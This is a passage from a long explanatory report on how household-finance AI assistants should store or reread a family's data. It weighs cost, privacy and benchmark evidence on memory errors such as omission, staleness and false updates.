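These numbers, however, come from a simulator, not a language model. It calculates each quality score with a formula that favours InKH. The formula gives each design its own starting score, then subtracts 0.11 when one of the other memory designs uses a stale entry, but only 0.04 when full InKH does. InKH was already 0.02 ahead of the version without invalidation in the opening round, before the simulator introduced the changes that make old entries false. The set-up also largely explains why stale use nearly disappears, since a system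 that can reliably spot and remove false entries will seldom use one. The simulation doesn't test the harder problem of whether a real model can spot them in a family's messages and bank deposits.

Borjigin and colleagues acknowledge using synthetic tasks and a simulated measure of quality, and they outline a follow-up with public market data and human scoring that they haven't yet run. True Trading builds trading agents, so it has an interest in the design looking good. The logic of the decay rule and the action threshold is worth borrowing, but the 0.815 figure doesn't show how well an agent would do with real users.

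## The case for rereading the source data each time

An agent that checks the bank's data for every question doesn't have to detect when a stored copy of a family's finances has gone out of date. Suppose the couple take $600 out of their $9,000 car savings on Tuesday to repair the boiler. On Wednesday the bank reports $8,400, but a stored balance would remain $9,000 until software detected the change. The bank's ledger also determines what they can spend, so when the two figures differ, the agent should discard the stored one.

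Some engineers would treat conversations the same way and have the model read the original messages instead of notes that other software made from them. They argue that every summary loses information, and that models can now read far more text than they could a few years ago, at lower prices.

### What a summary leaves out

In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions about a user's past conversations, either by reading all of them or by reading facts that Mem0's software had extracted. The model did better with the full conversations on all three tests. In the longest test, the conversations averaged 101,600 tokens and the extracted facts about 2,900.

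Their examples show how the losses happen. One user asked how many days had passed between a visit to MoMA and an exhibition at the Met. The software had stored "Interested in art-themed day trips" without the dates, so the model answered zero days instead of seven. Another user had been a marketing specialist at a startup, but the software had stored only that they managed interns there, so the model gave that as their old job. A third had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the record still had two, the same kind of error as with the couple's pay cut. A model reading the original messages would have seen both figures in order.

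These results come from a fairly crude record. A small, cheap model extracted the facts, and the experiment was run before Mem0 decided in April 2026 to stop overwriting old ones. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit warn against applying their findings to more structured memories. A record like TrackMem, which keeps dates and earlier values, should lose less information.

Even the best software has to write its record before anyone knows what the questions will be, so a careful record can still leave out details that matter later. Suppose the couple once mentioned that a dealer had offered $1,200 for their old car. An extraction model could reasonably skip that as a passing remark. But if the offer still stands when they ask about the new car, they need to save only $4,800 more, and the wait drops from nine months to seven. A better model can find the offer next year by rereading the original conversation,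 but not by reading a summary that left it out.

### What it costs to read two years of transactions

A household somewhat busier than the one in the first section might make 150 transactions a month. At about 25 tokens each, enough for a date, an amount, a merchant and a category, two years of them come to:

150 × 24 × 25 = 90,000 tokens

The two years of transactions are about eleven times as long as what GPT-4 could read at its release. Every current model in Anthropic's *Models overview* has a context window of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The two years fill about 9% of such a window, which could hold 22 years at the same rate.

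The table uses list prices from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of early December 2026. It covers only the cost of reading the data. A 1,000-token reply would add 4 cents on either of the two most expensive current models.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | One reading of 90,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 72¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 72¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 36¢ |
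| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | 18¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | 18¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from 0.9¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | $15 | $1.35 |

Some models used to cost more per token for long requests. Anthropic dropped its surcharge in March 2026, announcing in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that a 900,000-token request would cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a doubled input price for an earlier model above 272,000 tokens. Two years of transactions stay well below that threshold, though adding several years of conversations might push the total past it.

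Prompt caching makes repeated reading much cheaper. The provider temporarily stores its processed form of a text and gives a discount when a new request begins with the same text. Reading the 90,000 tokens from the cache cost 9 cents at the June rate in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and about 2 cents at the September rate in *Claude Fable 5.1*. It now costs 1.8 cents at the current rate in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The discount applies only up to the first difference between the old and new text. An app should therefore list the oldest transactions first, because a new purchase at the top would make the whole history count as new text.

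But a cache can expire before a family asks its next question about money. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, caches for GPT-5.6 and later models last at least 30 minutes, and writing to one costs a quarter more than ordinary reading. On GPT-6.2 Sol, reading would cost about 26 cents for five questions in one sitting, since only the first is charged at the full rate, and 90 cents for five questions on different days. OpenAI now also sells a 12-hour cache at two and a half times the ordinary reading price.

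In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, a memory system became cheaper than rereading the full history at about the tenth question. Extracting facts from a long history cost 4.4 cents once, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. Reading the full history cost 2.65 cents for the first question and 0.36 cents for each later one, assuming the history stayed in the cache. If it expires between questions, every full reading costs 2.65 cents, and memory is already cheaper at the second question (4.6 cents against 5.3).

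Either approach costs one family little. Rereading the source data for twenty separate questions a month on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $3.60, compared with about 10 cents if a memory system supplied 2,600 tokens each time, as TrackMem does. The cost matters more to a company with a free plan. A million users asking that many questions would cost $3.6 million a month at list prices, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

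### A large window doesn't guarantee a careful reading

A model can accept a text without making good use of all of it. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit cite research from 2024 in which models often missed information in the middle of long texts. Those models are old now, but *FinLifeBench* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from banking. It tested eleven models on up to 300 invented conversations between a customer and a bank. As the conversations accumulated, the models left out a growing share of the customer's life events, such as marriages and job changes, even though the text filled less than a quarter of the context window for ten of the eleven.

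Listing every event in 300 conversations is harder than answering one question about a car, so the result doesn't mean that a model would miss the checking rule. It does mean that fitting 90,000 tokens into a million-token limit doesn't guarantee that the model will use all of them. The token count is also approximate. The same 300 conversations, which were in Korean, came to 125,000 tokens for Claude models and 72,000 for GPT models, because each company divides text differently. The same bank history can therefore cost quite different amounts to process on two models with the same list price.

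### Querying the data and computing in code

An agent can answer most questions about money without the model reading all 3,600 transactions, because ordinary code can select the relevant ones from a database and add them up. For "How much did we spend on groceries this year?", the model writes a short query to add up this year's grocery payments, the software runs it and returns the total, and the model writes the reply. The answer uses the latest available data, but the model reads perhaps a few hundred tokens instead of 90,000.

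Developers can already buy tools for rereading the source data. *Add financial insights to your agent*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a service that lets an agent retrieve transactions, balances and account details from a customer's linked accounts. Era's add-on for Claude has tools to compare two periods, forecast spending and list recurring charges, according to its entry in Anthropic's directory. Some Claude models can also write a program that calls such tools, so the program can get the raw transactions while the model gets only the result. OpenAI charges 3 cents for 20 minutes of its smallest workspace for running code, a sixth of the price of one full reading on GPT-6.2 Sol.

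Code also does the arithmetic correctly, which matters more than the saving. OpenAI's launch announcement included a plan to save $705 a month, but the plan's own table of spending didn't support that figure. A few lines of code to divide each total by the number of months and subtract the proposed cap would have exposed the error.

Even with current data and correct arithmetic, the model can choose the wrong calculation. If the couple ask about the car at the end of October, the agent might average their pay over the past 12 months. Deposits were $5,200 in each of the first nine months and $4,400 in each of the last three, so the average is $5,000. Subtracting fixed costs of $3,700 leaves $1,300 a month, and the agent answers "five months". An average over the last three months gives the right answer, nine. A safer query would return the 12 monthly totals separately, which take up little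 room and would make the drop in August obvious.

### Errors in the bank data

An agent that rereads the ledger is reading a copy that the bank passed to an aggregator and the aggregator passed on, so the values it gets may be out of date. According to OpenAI's help page, the first sync usually takes minutes but occasionally several hours. If a bank's connection fails later, the Finances page may keep showing data from the last successful sync. The connection can also stop working until the user signs in again, for instance after a password change. Ehsan reports a similar warning from Anthropic, that balances in Claude may lag and users should check important figures with their bank. The Finances page shows when each account last synced, and an agent should check that date before relying on a balance.

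Missing accounts are harder to detect. Users choose which accounts to link, and some institutions don't support the connection. Suppose one partner earns $2,800 a month, the other earns $1,600, and together they spend $3,700. If the $1,600 is paid into an unlinked account, the agent would count only $2,800 of income and tell the couple they are overspending by $900 a month, when they are saving $700.

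The history may also be short. Claude can read up to two years, but according to Holtermann's *Can Cleo see my whole transaction history?*, the budgeting assistant Cleo gets only the last three months by default in the UK. Three months of data read in October wouldn't include a $1,200 car insurance premium paid last January. The premium averages $100 a month, and if the couple's fixed costs didn't already include it, the nine-month wait would become ten. A stored copy helps here because an app that saved the January payment still has it after the aggregator's window has moved on.

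Software can also misclassify or double-count transactions that arrive correctly. Besides the transfers and card repayments that it may count as spending, OpenAI warns about duplicate pending transactions. A restaurant might first reserve $80 and then charge $96 with the tip, and counting both would add $176 to the total. OpenAI doesn't give a rate for any of these faults, so it's unclear how often they affect an answer. Rereading the bank data doesn't fix them, because an agent that starts again next month won't have the user's corrections and will make the same mistakes.

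### Facts that only the conversations contain

Bank data record what a family did with its money but not why, so the couple's monthly $300 to one partner's parents doesn't appear as a loan repayment. Claude receives account names, so it can tell from a savings account named "Car" what the couple is saving for, but not whether the car matters more to them than a holiday. The data also don't show that the couple decided in spring not to repay the loan early, because the same $300 would go out each month if they had never considered it.

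OpenAI gives "My rent is split with my partner" as an example of something worth telling ChatGPT. Without that information, an agent might count the full rent as the user's expense and the partner's half as income, overstating both.

An agent can recover all of this by rereading the conversations, if someone kept them. Rereading therefore also requires a stored history, and a longer one than a maintained record. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's longest test, the conversations contained about 35 times as much text per user as the record. The transcript includes the $2,000 checking rule, but also the worries about one partner's job and whatever else the couple typed that evening.

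Products differ in how they handle bank figures from earlier chats. If a ChatGPT user disconnects a bank, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but the figures that ChatGPT quoted in past chats remain until the user deletes those chats. According to Era, Claude's finance feature doesn't search earlier chats that used bank data, so it rereads the bank data instead.

Sending the data to a model can also leave a copy with the company that runs it. Anthropic by default requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable models for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some business customers. If a budgeting app keeps no history but sends two years of transactions to Claude Fable 5.2 with each question, those transactions would by default still be stored for 30 days.

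## The case for storing as little as possible

An assistant can reread a family's bank data and old conversations only if a company keeps them, and privacy advocates doubt that the company needs most of that material. They start from data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only what a stated purpose requires and keep it no longer than the purpose lasts. UK data protection law requires personal information to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary", as quoted by the privacy-law blog Inside Privacy. For the couple, the purpose might be to work out when they can buy a car. That justifies keeping the car's price until they buy it, but not two years of pharmacy payments.

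### Why advocates want less stored

Financial records tend to lose their usefulness faster than their sensitivity. A payment to a debt counsellor two years ago hardly affects this month's budget, but it reveals as much about the family now as it did then. When OpenAI launched its bank link in May 2026, Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warned in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that such data can expose a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without full account numbers.

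Shetty also objected that OpenAI hadn't ruled out using the data for advertising, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". OpenAI says it doesn't sell user data or share conversations with advertisers, but a company can later change how it uses any data it hasn't deleted. Its owners can also change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*, OpenAI acquired the finance startup Hiro a month before the launch, and Hiro shut down and deleted all its user data by 13 May. Advocates of minimisation would welcome that deletion, but Hiro's customers had to rely on the company to carry it out.

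Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at Shetty's organisation and used to work on AI policy at Meta, expects commercial pressure to push companies to store more. Bogen argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company can keep customers by knowing more about them than its rivals do. Bogen also worries about information crossing contexts, since people may ask one assistant for budgeting advice and an explanation of their blood tests, then have it negotiate with a life insurer.

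The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, applies the same principle to agents. In January 2026, the ICO's William Malcolm said personal agents could help with household finances, and that the public needs assurance that their information is well managed. The ICO concedes in its report on such agents that "necessary" is difficult to define when an agent's tasks are open-ended. techUK, a trade association, lists "purpose creep" among the risks in that report, meaning that companies may describe their purposes too broadly. For example, a company could use "help with household finances" to justify storing almost anything.

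It helps to define the purpose of memory more narrowly. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a paper on deciding which users need memory and for what, treats memory as necessary when someone's use of an assistant is tied to long-term goals or changing circumstances. Saving for a car meets that test, but asking what last month's groceries cost doesn't, since the bank data already contain the answer.

### Ways to store less

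ChatGPT saves most of its memories without being told to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that users had initiated only 4.1% of the stored memories in chat histories donated by 80 people. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. Both studies cover ChatGPT's general memory, not its finance feature.

An assistant could ask before saving a fact, for example, "Shall I remember that you keep $2,000 in checking?" According to NAVEX, a compliance company, the ICO similarly suggests that developers can make an agent ask for permission when it needs personal information. But the questions interrupt people, and nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. If the couple decline to save the details of the parents' loan because the details feel private, the agent may answer nine months when the true figure is seven.

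Users face fewer questions if they can set a standing rule about what to forget. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories, one of them financial. They then built FENCE, which lets a user choose once which categories to keep out of memory. Software checks each message, keeps any matching conversation out of memory, and by default deletes the conversation after 24 hours. In a trial, 12 of 15 people found this easier to understand than ordinary memory controls. But a couple who switched on the financial category would lose the whole conversation, including their rule about the checking account. One participant suggested redacting the sensitive details and keeping the rest, which would suit a finance assistant better.

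Companies can also keep financial facts apart from everything else. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends dividing an agent's memory into compartments and setting retention periods, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. ChatGPT keeps its financial memories partly separate. However, OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that relevant memories may go to connected apps "when permitted", and doesn't list financial memories as an exception. Strict separation would prevent that sharing, but it would also keep useful facts from reaching the finance agent. If one partner mentioned a pregnancy in an ordinary chat, the agent couldn't use that information to revise the budget.

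#### Expiry dates and derived figures

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told The Record that users should delete both chats and memories once they no longer need them. Expiry dates would do that automatically. The agent might keep a dealer's offer for two weeks and the price of the car until the couple buy it. Expiry removes an old entry, whereas InKH's decay rule, described earlier, only lowers the agent's confidence in it. If the date is too early, the agent loses a rule that the family still follows.

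Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, proposes a way to choose what to delete when a memory exceeds its size limit. The software scores each entry and removes the lowest scores first:

score = (U − λs) ÷ w

In the formula, u is the entry's estimated usefulness, s its sensitivity from 0 to 1, w its length in tokens, and λ the weight given to privacy. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the other values are invented for illustration. The checking rule, with a usefulness of 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.2 and a length of 10 tokens, scores 0.08. A 40-token note about one partner's fear of losing their job, with a usefulness of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.8, scores slightly below zero and would be removed first. The formula requires someone to estimate usefulness before knowing what the family will ask next.

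The software could also store a derived limit, such as "$700 a month available for the car", instead of the salary and purchases behind it. Someone reading the record then wouldn't learn where the couple work or shop. But the same entry written in January would have been $1,500, with no indication that this figure depended on pay of $5,200. The software would have to recalculate the limit from the bank data every month.

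#### Storage on the user's device

When the record is kept on a phone or laptop, no company holds the permanent copy, but a company may still see the contents. FENCE sorts messages with a local model but sends the conversation and any retrieved memories to Google's Gemini, which writes the reply. If the couple's assistant worked this way, it would send the price, the checking rule and the loan off the device with the car question, along with any transactions the remote model had to read. The model's provider might keep a copy for a time, as Anthropic does by default with its Fable models.

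*As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict alternative, in which search and processing both happen on the device and nothing goes to a remote server. The drawback is that the models have to be smaller. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the local model caught 82% of the sensitive categories in a set of messages, while Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 94%.

A compromise is to use a remote model but send it less. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much a prompt can omit. They removed every sensitive detail they could, such as names, places and employers, then restored details step by step until the answer was as good as before. On everyday prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. The smallest of the nine models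 could do without just 19.3%. Their search compares each answer with one based on the full prompt, so it measures how much could be omitted but doesn't itself protect users. Models asked to predict what could be left out usually disclosed too much.

Answering the couple's question requires their income and savings, but not their names or employers. To keep those figures private too, the phone would have to do the division itself and send the remote model only the result, "nine months".

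Temporary chats are the simplest option because the user needs no new software. They create no memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. At the May launch they couldn't access linked accounts, so the couple would have to type in every figure. That is tolerable for a single awkward question, such as whether they could afford to lend a brother $2,000, but not for a plan they return to every month.

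### What the couple's record needs

Sorting the couple's facts by what the car question requires leaves little to store:

| Fact | Needed for the car question? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Car price, $15,000 | Yes | Save until they buy the car |
| Checking minimum, $2,000 | Yes | Save until they change it; confirm once a year |
| Parents' loan, $900 left at $300 a month | Yes | Save until the last payment |
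| Dealer's $1,200 offer for the old car | While it stands | Save until it lapses |
| Pay, fixed costs and savings balance | Yes | Read from the bank each time |
| Individual purchases | Only as monthly totals | Read from the bank; don't save |
| Worry about one partner's job | No | Don't save |

If the dealer's offer has lapsed, the agent needs only three stored facts (the price, the checking minimum and the loan), along with current pay, costs and savings from the bank, to reach the correct answer of seven months. A complete history wouldn't improve that answer.

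The table works because the question was known before anyone chose what to keep. A real assistant has to choose first.

### How much usefulness survives

Removing duplicate entries from an agent's memory makes its answers only a little less accurate. In *MemRefine*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare similar entries in a memory store and delete, merge or keep them until the store reached a target size. They asked 1,986 questions about long conversations and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct wording. With the store cut to 30% of its original size, the score fell from 0.401 to 0.363 for one memory system and from 0.283 to 0.251 for Mem0, a loss of roughly a tenth each. On a separate test of 60 questions, Mem0's correct answers fell from 31 to 24. These cuts remove repetition, so the smaller store may still contain every sensitive fact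 in the larger one.

Selecting by relevance can shrink a store much further. In *From Volume to Value*, Lee, Kim and Gong (2026) built EPIC, which keeps only items related to a user's known preferences. EPIC used about 2,400 times less memory than the best alternative they tested, and its answers followed the user's preferences 18.79 percentage points more often. On a phone, its memory took up less than a megabyte. But most of the material it discarded was Wikipedia articles and web pages, and a family's financial history contains far less that is obviously irrelevant. EPIC was also given the user's preferences in advance.

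Compression can lose facts that people mention only once. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) used 100 conversations in which users disclosed safety-critical facts in passing. It compressed the model's working memory of each conversation before the next question was known, as a phone with limited space would have to. At 20% of the original size, none of the methods kept any block of those facts. The paper recommends storing lasting facts in a separate record, which is also the safer place for a minimum checking balance that the couple mentioned once in March.

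Alqithami reports a good balance between memory and privacy. In 300 simulated runs with six forgetting policies and five size limits, the best policy, which combined several methods, scored about 0.911 out of 1. But privacy makes up only 15% of that score, so an agent could leak at every opportunity and still score 0.85 if it did everything else perfectly. None of these experiments used real household finances.

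### What deletion destroys

Defenders of keeping a full history reply that old facts do harm only when a model uses them at the wrong time. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps every original statement in an archive and selects evidence separately for each question. Such a system would leave out the $5,200 when asked about current pay, but would retrieve it when asked, "Why did you tell us four months in September?"

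Li and Li tested a memory system on 78 questions about facts that had changed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system answered 94% correctly. When it left replaced facts available, accuracy fell to 60%, so the advocates of deletion are right that old facts mislead. But accuracy also fell, from 94% to 82%, when the model had to build its memory before seeing the question, as a minimal record requires. Across three tests, building the memory first lowered accuracy by 11.5 to 18 points.

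Without the note about one partner's job, the agent can't explain why the couple decided against repaying the loan early. It also can't detect slow changes. If their grocery bill starts at $600 a month and rises by 1% every month, it reaches about $760 after two years and cuts their monthly surplus by $160. Over any three months it rises by only about $18 to $22, which looks like ordinary variation.

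Disputing a charge requires exact details. Suppose a gym keeps charging $60 a month after one partner cancelled on 3 August. The bank can supply the charges, so the agent doesn't need its own copy, but the cancellation date may exist only in a conversation. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found that dates were among the details that couldn't be retrieved once software had condensed a conversation into facts.

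Some of this evidence can be stored in a smaller form. Monthly totals for ten spending categories over two years come to 240 numbers, compared with 3,600 transactions, and would show the rise in grocery spending without listing individual shops. A dated line for each major decision, with the figures behind it, would explain the answer given in September. Neither would help with the gym unless someone had realised in August that the cancellation date was worth saving.

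## Whether agents keep the record complete and current

Even if the couple's agent stores only the three facts it needs for the car question, each of them can go missing, go out of date or get mixed up with somebody else's. In 2026 several research teams measured how often such errors happen and found high rates, both when software maintains a record and when a model rereads the original conversations.

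### Four kinds of error

*Omission* means the record lacks a fact the user mentioned. *Staleness* means the record still presents an outdated fact as current. *Wrong attribution* attaches a true fact to the wrong person, amount or date. A *false update* changes or deletes an entry that should have stayed as it was.

Any of these can make the car estimate wrong. The couple still need $6,000 and have $700 a month left over, so the correct estimate is nine months unless they take on a new expense.

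| Error | What the couple wrote | What the record holds | Agent's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Our daughter starts nursery next month, it's $300 a month" | No nursery fee | 9 months | 15 months |
| Staleness | Nothing, although their pay fell in August | Pay of $5,200 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Wrong attribution | "My sister keeps $5,000 in checking" | A checking minimum of $5,000 | 13 months | 9 months |
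| False update | "If we found one for $12,000, we'd take it" | A car price of $12,000 | 5 months | 9 months |

After the false update, the couple would have $12,500 in five months and be $2,500 short of the car they actually want. Missing the sister's $5,000 makes the agent too cautious, which can also cost them money if thirteen months seems so long that they take out a car loan. The two errors need different remedies. Telling the software to record more would reduce omissions but would probably produce more false updates.

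### Facts that never reach the record

FinLifeBench, the banking test in which models left out more life events as the conversations accumulated, provides the most detailed evidence on omission. Lee and colleagues, from Seoul National University and the online bank KakaoBank, invented 20 customers and gave each a sequence of 20 life events, such as a marriage, a job change or a house move. A program kept the sequences plausible, for example by not letting a customer divorce before marrying. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote 300 short Korean conversations between each customer and the bank, 6,000 in all.

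The customers rarely announce an event. In one conversation, a customer checking whether their salary has arrived mentions that it now comes from Onsaemiro Design, on the 25th of the month. A careful reader would infer a change of job. Other conversations are decoys, in which a customer cancels a plan or makes an ordinary request that only looks like evidence of an event.

After every 15 conversations, each of eleven models read everything so far and listed the customer's events, choosing from 24 types, along with the conversation that first revealed each one. An entry counts as correct only if both parts are right. The scores are standard ones:

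recall = correct entries ÷ events that happened

precision = correct entries ÷ entries listed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models' average recall fell from 0.591 after 15 conversations to 0.445 after 300. By the end, the average model did about as well as one that lists 12 events for a customer who has had 20 and gets nine right, which gives a recall of 0.45, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.56. The length of the history explains only part of the shortfall, because after 15 conversations there was only one event to find and the models still got it wrong about four times in ten.

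Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average F1, at 0.748, and GPT-OSS 120B the lowest, at 0.124. Gemini produced a complete and correct list at only 11% of the checkpoints.

Most errors were omissions. The models missed 46.7% of events and linked another 7.2% to the wrong conversation, but only three of their 27,467 entries recorded a cancelled plan as something that had happened. Listed events have therefore usually happened, but an event's absence from the list is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

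These figures probably overstate the problem for a household agent today. Lee and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning settings in late July 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger ones since. Listing every event, with no question to indicate what matters, is also harder than answering "When can we buy the car?" But the test is more orderly than real life, with fictional customers and exactly one event in every 15 conversations. It also tests only rereading, because the models received the full conversations and had no memory system.

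A memory system has to spot each fact when it comes up, usually from one conversation at a time. Tao and colleagues tested this step separately by comparing what models saved with a reference record that human reviewers had checked. Proprietary models saved 18% of the reference entries on average, and open-weight models (those that anyone can download) saved 15%. Many of the missing entries evidently didn't matter for the test questions, because GPT-5.6 Sol saved only 13% and still answered 70% of the questions correctly from its own memory. It answered 96% correctly when the researchers supplied the right entries. This 26-point gap is a better measure of the damage than the share of entries saved, but it includes errors in updating and retrieval as well as omissions.

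Switching to a better model later doesn't fill the gaps. In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) had three models of different strengths build records from one long conversation and then answer questions from each other's records. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 87% of 152 questions correctly from a Zep graph it had written itself, but only 45% from one written by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored 43% on its own graph, so using the stronger model to read that graph added only two percentage points. A company that upgrades its finance assistant would therefore have to rebuild its customers' records from the original conversations, if it still has them.

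### Old facts that still look current

In the other half of FinLifeBench, the models had to fill in all 34 fields of a customer's financial record, including employer, salary day, rent, loans and savings goals. The models received the starting values and all the conversations so far, and gave each field a value and a status: current, superseded, stale, unknown or not applicable.

The models recognised only 6.2% of the superseded values and 10.4% of the stale ones, and labelled roughly 70% of each kind as current. Their overall accuracy of 85.4% obscures these errors because most values were current, and a program that labelled every value "current" would have scored 73.8%. In the couple's case, a model that had read about the cut in hours should mark the $5,200 as stale even before it learns the new figure. At these rates, it would label it as current about two times in three.

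A model can also recognise an event without correctly updating the details it changes. In 24% of the cases where Lee and colleagues could compare the two tasks, a model listed the event correctly but got at least one affected field wrong. A household agent with this fault might acknowledge the shorter hours but still use the old pay in its calculations.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, concentrated on changes that nobody states outright. In one of their examples, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Nothing in the second remark contradicts the first, but an assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The researchers wrote 400 such situations and tested each in three ways, which for the couple's pay might look like this:

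- "Do we still take home $5,200?" The agent has to recognise that the figure is out of date.
- "Since we take home $5,200, how much can we save?" It has to reject the false assumption.
- "When can we buy the car?" It has to use the new pay although the question mentions neither figure.

The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions, which is worrying because people who have forgotten to update a record will probably ask questions that assume it is still correct. The researchers also distinguish direct changes to a fact from changes that affect it indirectly. For example, if one partner starts working from home, the couple's pay stays the same but they may no longer need the car. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for tracking which memories depend on which others, points out that similarity search can't solve this, because a stale memory may still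 closely match the question.

Models could be failing to find the relevant remark, or finding it and failing to draw the conclusion. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish between these two failures. It simulates six months of conversation, about 163,000 tokens, for each of 360 users. Life events change some of the users' preferences, but the users mention only the events. For example, one user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and from then on wanted direct frameworks. The model must choose the reply that best suits the user from five options. If the preference has changed, one of the options matches the old preference.

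The best of 25 models scored 52.8%. On average, the models chose the outdated preference in 29.2% of their wrong answers, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models exceeded 25%.

The most useful results come from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 200 of the questions:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
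| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant text didn't help, so the models weren't simply losing the remark in a long history. Adding the sentence helped by 22 and 11 points. Notes did worst, even though Li and colleagues had told the models to write down any preference that changed.

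The test is less about money than about how an assistant should talk, such as whether a nervous user wants a story or a list of steps. Its right answers are also debatable. Three people answered a sample of 60 questions after seeing the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of the questions, but all three agreed on only 70%. In a separate study of 160 people over 13 weeks, the same researchers found that 17.5% of planned events substantially changed several related preferences. An agent that rewrote a family's goals after every new job or house move would therefore usually be wrong. It would do better to ask, "Did your pay change when your hours did?", because the reply would supply the one sentence the models needed.

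### Entries that change when they shouldn't

FinLifeBench also shows how often models alter fields that should have stayed the same. Between one checkpoint and the next, 7.6% of the fields should have changed. The models updated 59.8% of those correctly, left 18.9% as they were, and changed 20.5% to something wrong. Among the fields that should not have changed, they altered 11.6%. The needless changes are more of a problem than the percentages suggest, because so few fields are due to change. For a record of 34 fields:

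- about 2.6 fields should change, and the models miss 18.9% of them, or 0.5 of a field
- about 31.4 fields should stay the same, and the models alter 11.6% of them, or 3.6 fields

Records are usually scored by the share of fields that are right at a given moment. This score obscures how well a model tracks changes, because most fields seldom change. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 0.801, but a program that ignored the conversations and copied the starting record would have scored 0.669. Lee and colleagues therefore also used granular change accuracy, which compares the changes in a model's answers with the changes that should have occurred, and which falls with missed, wrong or needless changes. Copying scored 0.177 on this measure, and the best model, again Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.470. No model got all 34 fields right at more than 3% of checkpoints.

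Each checkpoint in this test was a fresh request, so the models never saw their earlier answers and could not overwrite them. A needless change therefore means that a model read largely the same conversations twice and gave different answers. This counts against rereading, because a couple who asked about the car in October and again in November could get two different checking minimums without having changed the rule. A stored entry stays the same until software edits it.

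However, software also edits records badly. Tao and colleagues gave each model a correct existing record, the latest conversation and the correct new entries, and had it decide what to delete or add. On average, 78% of the deletions by proprietary models and 84% of those by open-weight models were wrong. If the couple's agent deleted the checking rule this way, nothing in the record would show that the rule had existed. These results support Mem0's decision in April to stop deleting facts.

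Keeping everything causes trouble later, when a model has to choose between several versions of a fact. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MINTEval* with 15,600 questions about information that people or programs kept revising, including Wikipedia articles, computer code and long conversations. The histories averaged 138,800 tokens. Two of the memory systems they tested could add, edit or delete entries, but 88% of one system's operations and 66% of the other's were additions, often where an edit would have been right.

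The systems answered 47.5% of questions about the latest value correctly, but only 21.0% of those about an earlier value and 26.5% of those that combined several values. The household equivalents would be "What do we earn?", "What did we earn when you told us four months?" and "How many times have we raised the car budget?" On the Wikipedia questions, the model did not receive the necessary evidence in 41.7% of cases, because the software had either not kept it or not retrieved it.

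The models were small, which probably explains some of this. *MINTEval* also includes full-context reading, which scored 21.0%, but the model could read only 65,000 tokens at a time, so that figure is a poor guide to current models with million-token windows. Two findings should apply better to current models. Explicit dates reduced the losses on questions about earlier values, which supports storing each fact's provenance. One memory system also became more accurate when it processed the history in larger pieces, apparently because each round of rewriting risked losing information.

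### Figures attached to the wrong thing

Conversations about money contain many numbers that look alike. FinLoCoMo, the benchmark that Cheung and colleagues created to test TrackMem, has 15 conversations between pairs of investors, spread over 191 to 612 days. A typical conversation contains about 300 figures. Both speakers have their own price targets for some of the same shares, and they mix real decisions with plans and guesses.

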